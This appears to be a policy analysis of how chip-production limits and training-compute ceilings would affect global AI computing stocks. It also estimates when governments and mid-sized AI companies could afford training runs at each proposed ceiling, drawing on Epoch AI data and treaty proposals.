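A call to stop chip production could mean a ban on new chip factories, on new generations of chips, or on making AI chips at all. The first two would still let the world's computing power grow quickly.

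Without new fabs, manufacturers could still make better chips in the fabs they have. TSMC is already converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production and getting more wafers out of its plants. AI companies could also outbid makers of phones and computers for wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. In principle, they could have had nine times as many wafers without any new logic fabs, although their share has probably grown since.

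Packaging leaves much less room for growth. The same four companies took 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS output, so they could have expanded by only about a fifth before someone had to add packaging capacity. A ban that covered logic fabs but allowed new packaging plants and memory factories might take years to slow AI chip production.

If no new chip generations were allowed, manufacturers could build any number of fabs but could make only existing chips. The rule would have to cover chip designs as well as manufacturing processes. TSMC says its next major process, due in 2028, will fit almost 20% more circuitry into the same area than its 2-nanometer process and run 10–15% faster at the same power. Together, these gains would provide about a third more computing from the same silicon. AI chips have recently improved by about that much every year, so most of their progress must come from sources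 other than new manufacturing processes.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, projected that better chips would multiply output by 1.35 each year and greater production would multiply it by 1.65, for combined growth of about 2.2-fold. Actual growth has been faster, at 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch. If chips improved as forecast, production must have grown about 1.85-fold a year.

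### How fast the total would grow

Suppose the computing power of the chips sold has tripled every year, and this year's sales are *F*. Last year's were a third of that, the year before's a ninth, and so on. All the chips ever sold then add up to

F × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 1.5F

or a year and a half of current output. If output stays at *F* for three more years, the total rises from 1.5*F* to 4.5*F*. It triples even though nobody has added any capacity, because output at the time of the freeze is so large compared with everything that came before.

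Real sales fit this example fairly well. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Its estimates add up to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents by September 2025, of which 11.6 million were sold in the previous twelve months. The total was therefore 1.4 years of output at that year's rate. If sales grew 2.5-fold over the next twelve months, the total reached about 45 million by September 2026, or 1.6 years of output at the new rate.

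The next table starts from the tripling example and applies each policy for three years. It assumes that output grows 2.5-fold a year without limits, that every chip works for exactly four or eight years and then stops, and that a ban on new fabs also prevents AI companies from taking capacity from other industries.

| Policy | Total after three years, four-year life (today = 1) | Total after three years, eight-year life (today = 1) |
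|---|---|---|
| No limits | 17 | 17 |
| No new generations, more fabs allowed | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| No new fabs, better chips allowed | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Output frozen (no new fabs or generations) | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| No new AI chips | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Chip lifetimes matter more in the long run. When output is frozen, the total grows until old chips wear out as fast as new ones arrive. It then equals one year's output times the chips' life, which is 2.7 times today's total if chips last four years and 5.3 times if they last eight. Under a ban on all new AI chips, four-year chips would all be gone after four years. With eight-year chips, the total would fall by only 4% in the first five years, because most chips in service today are new.

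Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. But owners often replace chips because better ones are available, and a halt would remove much of that reason. Google and Microsoft have run some GPUs for eight or nine years, and in 2026 Meta decided to keep some older data centers running longer because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough. Under a strict ban, a lifespan of eight years looks more realistic than four.

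The price of a training run wouldn't simply follow these totals. If new chip generations were illegal, the price of an operation would stop falling, except where sellers cut their margins or learned to make the same chips more cheaply. After three years, a run would cost 2.6 times what it would have cost with chips improving at 37% a year, so each year of the ban would delay a late entrant by about a year. If only new fabs were illegal, better designs would keep lowering the cost of an operation, but buyers would compete for a limited number of chips, so sellers could keep much of the saving.

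### Proposals to limit production

The idea is older than the current AI boom. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern argued that governments could delay the emulation of human brains on computers by regulating chip fabs. Fabs are very expensive and small ones are uneconomic, so building many small plants to escape regulation would itself raise prices and slow progress. Gwern also wrote that regulation would make computing more expensive for everyone, including people in poor countries, and slow economic growth.

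MIRI's draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would allow chip production to continue under monitoring. Member states could normally sell AI chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not be presumed approved, because chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. MIRI's team worries especially about a country that joins the treaty, builds its own supply chain and then withdraws.

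These figures are a reason to restrict chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. If a country imports one year's worth of chips and then loses access, its stock wears out, but if it imports the factory, it can maintain four or eight times as many chips indefinitely, provided it can also get materials and repairs.

Members could not sell chips or equipment to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, though the notes suggest that members could forbid this too. If monitoring proved impossible, MIRI's fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips. MIRI prefers to avoid such a ban because the chips have many valuable uses apart from AI research.

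*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines production quotas with limits built into the chips and a system for tracking chips and their buyers. Regulators could set the quota anywhere between a freeze and a ban. To hold the world's computing power steady in the long run, they would have to cut output to about 38% of today's level if chips last four years, or 19% if they last eight. The quota would have to be even lower in the first few years, because few chips would be old enough to need replacing.

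The most drastic of these proposals, Knaan Harpaz's *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), calls for a complete halt to the production and sale of new AI accelerators for training clusters, enforced through controls on EUV machines and agreements with chip manufacturers. Harpaz argues that algorithms spread freely and data centers are easy to hide, while an advanced fab costs over $20 billion, takes years to build and depends on a single supplier of lithography machines. He also wants to stop developers of open models from catching up with the leading companies, because anyone can cheaply remove the safety training from a downloadable model. He accepts that the halt would cost trillions of dollars and disrupt weather forecasting, medical imaging and other uses of the same chips.

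Any of these limits would need China's agreement, at least to last long. Knaan Harpaz thinks China might accept a freeze because it is behind in chipmaking and would otherwise fall further behind. Chinese officials could just as easily conclude that a freeze would make their disadvantage permanent.

### What the existing chips could do

A halt in chip-factory expansion would come too late to put a low training-compute ceiling out of reach. At 40% utilization, 1% of an estimated 45 million H100-equivalents could complete about 5,600 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year. The same chips could complete only five or six runs of 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed ceiling, so a chip shortage would matter much more there. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to look for clusters of a few hundred GPUs. Knaan Harpaz dismisses small-scale cheating because training takes clusters of more than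 50,000 GPUs, which is a fair point only for frontier models.

A halt would also make existing chips more valuable, as the 2026 shortage did for used B200s. Companies and countries that already owned large clusters would receive a windfall, and everyone else would have to rent from them or pay more for used chips. Higher prices would make smuggling more profitable. A halt would hurt a late entrant mainly through these higher prices, since the chips it needs would still exist but their owners would have better-paying uses for them.

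Another danger is that the agreement ends and its members race to use their chips. A tenth of the chips estimated to exist today, working together for 100 days, could perform about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 16 times the highest proposed ceiling. Linking that many chips would be very hard, so this is an upper limit for a sudden race. After three years of chip production at today's level, a tenth of the total could perform about 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP. With no limits on production, it could perform about 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP.

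Limiting production therefore makes a sudden end to the agreement less dangerous in terms of hardware, because new fabs would still take years to build. But researchers could keep improving algorithms during the halt and then apply the improvements all at once to existing chips. Knaan Harpaz replies that governments could lift the moratorium gradually. That would work for a planned ending, but not if a major power walked out. A shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow algorithm research too, though nobody knows by how much.

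### How a ceiling would affect demand for chips

A ceiling might lower chip prices even if chip production were not limited, because the leading companies would no longer need chips for ever-larger training runs. The direct effect would probably be small. Epoch AI finds that the top AI laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power. Suppose they used half of it, all for research and development. By Denain and Wu's estimates, final training runs account for about 10–23% of spending on research and development computing, so these runs would use 5–11% of the world's total. Ending them would free as much computing power as manufacturers now add in one to two months.

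The leaders wouldn't end them completely, since they could still train many models at the ceiling. An agreement like MIRI's, which also restricts research into new algorithms, would free more chips.

Companies would keep running finished models in any case, and AI agents have made this a large and growing source of demand for chips. Wei expects demand for AI chips to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, though he says it could dip before then. If companies bought chips mainly to run models, designers might spend more on fast memory and less on arithmetic, which would slow the fall in the price of training.

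Expectations about future models could affect chip orders more than training runs do. Companies order chips years ahead for models they hope will be much better than today's. If a ceiling convinced investors that those models weren't coming, orders could fall long before existing chips were idle. The fall in AI shares and the unsold servers of late 2026 show how quickly that confidence can weaken, even without a treaty.

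A glut would help late entrants by lowering rents. If the rent for an H100 fell from $2.74 an hour to $1.62, which is what a fully used chip costs its owner, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $1.1 million instead of $1.9 million. That saving equals about 20 months of hardware progress at 37% a year. Rents could fall below the owner's cost for a while. TSMC's new 3-nanometer fabs would add to the glut if a ceiling took effect as they opened in 2027 and 2028.

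## Who can afford which ceiling, and when

At October 2026 rents, a training run costs about $1.9 million at 10^24 FLOP, $19 million at 10^25, $190 million at 10^26 and $1.9 billion at 10^27. Almost any state could pay for 10^24 today, and India or Canada could pay for 10^25 with a tenth of what each has set aside for AI computing. A late entrant with $50 million for one run would have to wait until 2030 or 2031 for 10^26, and until the second half of the 2030s for 10^27. If the $50 million also had to cover experiments and staff, the entrant would have to wait another three to seven years for 10^26.

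### Government programs

Governments intend little of their AI budgets for training any one model, even though the budgets look large next to these bills. India has published the most detail. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, or about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar, according to official figures from India's upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Computing gets 45.6 billion rupees ($507 million), and most of the rest goes to an innovation center, startup financing, skills courses and applications.

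Funding for the India AI Mission has been slow to arrive. According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the mission spent only 0.2 billion rupees in its first year, and the government then cut the second year's budget from 20 billion to 8 billion. Including the 10 billion ($111 million) budgeted for the year to March 2027, the first three years add up to less than a fifth of the mission's total budget.

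Indian generative models account for over 85% of the computing subsidies, which exceed 11 billion rupees. That share is at least $104 million, enough to rent H100s for five training runs of 10^25 FLOP. PIB, the government's press service, counts twelve such models in development, so the average team would get about $9 million, enough for four runs of 10^24 FLOP but less than half of one at 10^25. The subsidies exceed the mission's total spending by then, so the government has probably promised some of the money but not yet paid it.

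India also offers more than 38,000 high-end GPUs at 65 rupees ($0.72) an hour, PIB reports. If they were all H100s in one cluster, they could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 76 days. But *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists 15 providers, so the average provider would have about 2,500 GPUs and need nearly four months for a 10^25 FLOP run. By August the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, an average of about 39,000 each. On H100s, that is less than 6 × 10^22 FLOP per project, although the teams building foundation models may have separate allocations.

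A system India has ordered for a government data center in Delhi would suit a single large run better. It will perform about 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second. If that is its 16-bit speed, it will match about 1,100 H100s and could complete 10^24 FLOP in under four weeks, or 10^25 in nine months.

Some critics think India should not subsidize computing at all. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that computing gets cheaper anyway, so the subsidy mostly brings lower prices forward by a few years, and that the money would do more good spent on data in India's own languages. His timing is about right. For an H100, 65 rupees is roughly a quarter of the October market rent, and hardware progress at 37% a year would take about four years to cut the rent that far. But rents can also rise, as they did by 41% in the six months to April 2026. Waiting also delays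 when a team starts learning to run a large cluster.

Canada has promised C$2 billion for computing over five years from 2024–25, which is more than India has promised. MLex's *Canadian federal government outlines CAD $2 billion in AI spending* converts this to $1.4 billion. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* allocates up to C$700 million to help companies build data centers, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, and up to C$300 million ($210 million) to help Canadian businesses buy computing. Only the C$300 million could pay directly for a rented training run.

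The main public supercomputer could get at most C$800 million ($560 million), because the government may spend C$200 million on expanding existing machines. If 60% of that C$800 million went to servers, it would pay for 3,700 to 6,100 GB300s at the rack prices given earlier. A project given a tenth of the machine's time for a year could perform 1.2–1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. In April 2026, though, the government was still inviting applications to build the supercomputer, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026).

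The United Arab Emirates has by far the largest computing plans of any middle power. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a 2025 agreement with the United States that includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A 100-day training run at 10^27 FLOP takes about 115,000 GB300s, less than a quarter of one year's imports. But foreign companies, including OpenAI, are building there too, so Emirati developers would control only some of the chips.

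The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI Gigafactories by June 2025, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that it then delayed its formal call for proposals. They also found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating in South Korea, Italy or Australia. Germany has a €5 billion federal package on AI, according to Chatham House, but it also pays for worker training, so the total doesn't show how much Germany could spend on one model.

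### Mid-sized companies

A company can concentrate its money on a few models more easily than a government can, but even companies use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that all final runs combined took 12% of research computing at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. A tenth is therefore a reasonable guess at the share that could go to a single run.

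MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. Neither could have paid for this from sales. Epoch AI lists revenue of $53 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and $27 million for Z.ai in the first six, while each company's expenses exceeded $310 million. Mid-sized developers like these depend on investors, who may lose patience before the companies can afford to reach a ceiling.

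The Indian startup Sarvam has similar means. A $300 million funding round valued it at $1.5 billion, and the government was to take 1–2% of the company in return for subsidized computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At that valuation the stake would be worth $15–30 million, about the price of one run at 10^25. The Canadian company Cohere has a government commitment of up to C$240 million ($168 million), according to Lockwood's *Canadian sovereign AI*. That is close to the price of a 10^26 run, but Cohere has to spend the money on a data center it is building with CoreWeave.

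The next table shows the largest run that a tenth of each budget would buy, at 40% utilization and October rents.

| Budget | Amount | A tenth | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, computing, five years | $507 million | $51 million | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| India, whole mission, 2026–27 | $111 million | $11 million | 6 × 10^24 |
| Canada, whole strategy, five years | $1.4 billion | $140 million | 7 × 10^25 |
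| Canada, help with buying computing | $210 million | $21 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| MiniMax, one year of research computing | $141 million | $14 million | 7 × 10^24 |
| Z.ai, one year of research computing | $216 million | $22 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sarvam, one funding round | $300 million | $30 million | 1.6 × 10^25 |

Every budget easily reaches 10^24 FLOP, and none reaches 10^26. Whether a budget reaches 10^25 depends on how efficiently the team uses its chips. A team as inefficient as the Apertus team would get about half as much training compute for its money, and only the five-year totals for India and Canada would still reach 10^25.

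### Who has trained at these levels

Fewer organizations have trained a model at 10^25 FLOP than could afford to. Epoch AI's list of models above that level, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries from twelve developers. Seven of the developers are American and three are Chinese. The other two are France's Mistral, with two models, and the Saudi oil company Aramco, with one.

| Developer's country | Models above 10^25 | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
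|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| China | 4 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) |

Two of the three models from outside the United States and China are so close to the line that they may not belong on the list. Epoch AI estimated the compute for the first Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its training cost and a French cloud provider's prices. Its estimate for Metabrain is the same, and it calls both figures low-precision. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether another 22 models are above the line.

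Public institutions have trained models between 10^24 and 10^25, as Falcon-180B in the UAE and Apertus-70B in Switzerland show.

The share of large AI models from countries other than the United States and China shrinks as the compute threshold rises. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, an earlier survey of models above 10^23 FLOP, found that over half came from the United States and a quarter from China, leaving somewhat less than a quarter for other countries. Their share is 9% above 10^25 FLOP and zero above 10^26 FLOP. The concentration seems to have continued. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data, last updated in August 2026, shows the two countries with nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

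The pattern is similar for notable models of any size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. The electronics group LG built four of South Korea's five. Evidently, a country without a major known cluster can still produce capable developers, which is consistent with the ease of renting a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

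The number of large models is growing quickly. Epoch AI counted one model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and 33 little more than two years later. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by the start of 2030, a total that doubles roughly every year. Its projections for 2030 range from 61 models in the conservative scenario to 528 in the aggressive one.

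This projection is little help in predicting when late entrants will arrive. It assumes that spending on the largest run triples every year until 2030, and hardware prices affect the result much less. It also counts models, and a leading developer can release several a year.

Few states have tried to train a model at 10^25, even though it costs less than $20 million. This is partly because they lack the skill and tend to divide their budgets among many teams, but the reward is also small at present. By the time a newcomer finishes such a model, the leaders have moved on, and the newcomer could have adapted one of their open models for a fraction of the price. A ceiling at 10^25 would hold the leaders there, so more states would probably try. The number that have tried so far may therefore understate how many would train at a ceiling they could afford.

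### When each ceiling becomes affordable

Take a late entrant that can spend $50 million on one run and wants to reach 10^26 FLOP. The bill of $190 million is 3.8 times its budget. If performance per dollar improves 37% a year, the wait is

ln(3.8) / ln(1.37) = 1.335 / 0.315 = 4.2 years

The cost falls to $139 million after one year, $101 million after two, $74 million after three and $54 million after four, and it drops below $50 million early in 2031. At 49% a year, it drops below $50 million after 3.3 years, in the spring of 2030.

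The table repeats this for budgets of $20 million, $50 million and $200 million, starting in December 2026. In one column, prices stay flat until December 2028 and then fall at the 37% rate, which would happen if the chip and memory shortages lasted about as long as suppliers expect. In another, the late entrant always pays three times the normal price. A Chinese developer that has to use Huawei's chips would pay roughly that much, as would any developer that wastes half its computing time and pays 50% too much for it. Each budget keeps pace with inflation.

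| Ceiling and budget | 37% a year | 49% a year | Flat for two years, then 37% | Threefold premium, 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, $20 million | Now | Now | Now | 2030 |
| 10^25, $50 million | Now | Now | Now | 2027 |
| 10^25, $200 million | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 10^26, $20 million | 2034 | 2032 | 2036 | 2037 |
| 10^26, $50 million | 2031 | 2030 | 2033 | 2034 |
| 10^26, $200 million | Now | Now | Now | 2030 |
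| 10^27, $20 million | 2041 | 2038 | 2043 | 2044 |
| 10^27, $50 million | 2038 | 2036 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 10^27, $200 million | 2034 | 2032 | 2036 | 2037 |

All three budgets already cover a run at 10^24, even with the threefold premium, which raises its cost to only $5.7 million. Some of the other entries marked "now" are less certain. A $20 million budget covers a $19 million run only if nothing goes wrong. At Apertus's overall efficiency, the same run would cost about $36 million, and the late entrant would have to wait until late 2028. The dates in the 2040s are even less reliable, because they assume that chips keep improving at today's pace for another fifteen years or more.

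States can also shorten the wait by spending more. With compute per dollar growing 37% a year, each doubling of the budget saves 2.2 years. Four countries with $50 million each could pool their money and pay for a 10^26 run today. Any one of them alone would have to wait until 2031. To pool their money, they would have to agree on who controls the model.

The level of the ceiling matters more than most of the obstacles that late entrants face. Raising it tenfold delays them by 7.3 years if hardware progresses at 37% a year, or 5.8 years at 49%. A threefold price premium delays them by only 3.5 years at the slower rate, and more expensive memory by only a few months. Moving from the lowest proposed ceiling, 10^24, to the highest, 10^27, adds 17 to 22 years. Negotiators who choose a high ceiling to leave room for useful research therefore also keep most countries from matching the leaders'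 largest runs for a long time.

### The cost of the whole program

Suppose the $50 million has to cover the whole program instead of just the final run. Paying a team of 25 large-company salaries for a year costs $8 million, which leaves $42 million for computing. The next table shows the year when $42 million becomes enough, at 37% a year, for three estimates of the total computing a program needs. The lowest is Cottier and colleagues' median for developing one model, and the others are the ratios at MiniMax and Z.ai.

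| Ceiling | Final run only, $50 million | Total computing 2.2 times the final run | 4.4 times | 8.1 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 10^25 | Now | Now, barely | 2029 | 2031 |
| 10^26 | 2031 | 2034 | 2036 | 2038 |
| 10^27 | 2038 | 2041 | 2043 | 2045 |

A state building just one model should be nearer the lowest estimate. Epoch AI argues that it may not save much more by copying the leaders, because MiniMax and Z.ai can also copy them and still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. The leaders can copy followers too, and researchers move between the two groups in both directions.

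Staff could become a bigger obstacle than computing. In Epoch AI's figures, staff cost about a third as much as research computing at MiniMax and two-fifths as much at Z.ai. Z.ai's staff cost $72 million in half a year, more than the $50 million budget. A team the size of GPT-4's would cost about $94 million a year. If a run at 10^27 needed that many people, a $50 million program could not pay for it, however cheap computing became. A team of 25 may be enough at 10^24, but assuming so at 10^26 and above is optimistic unless AI agents take over much of the work.

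The largest companies can easily afford to reach any of these ceilings. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, a training run at 10^27 would cost the company less than three weeks' spending.

Without a ceiling, middle powers would need far more than any budget considered here to compete with such companies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, as Reed reports. Under a ceiling of 10^27, a program would need about $20 billion of computing, even if it were as heavy on experiments as OpenAI's in 2024, when final runs used only about a tenth of research computing. That is 4% of Leicht's figure, though his figure probably also covers running the models, which a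 ceiling on training would not make cheaper.
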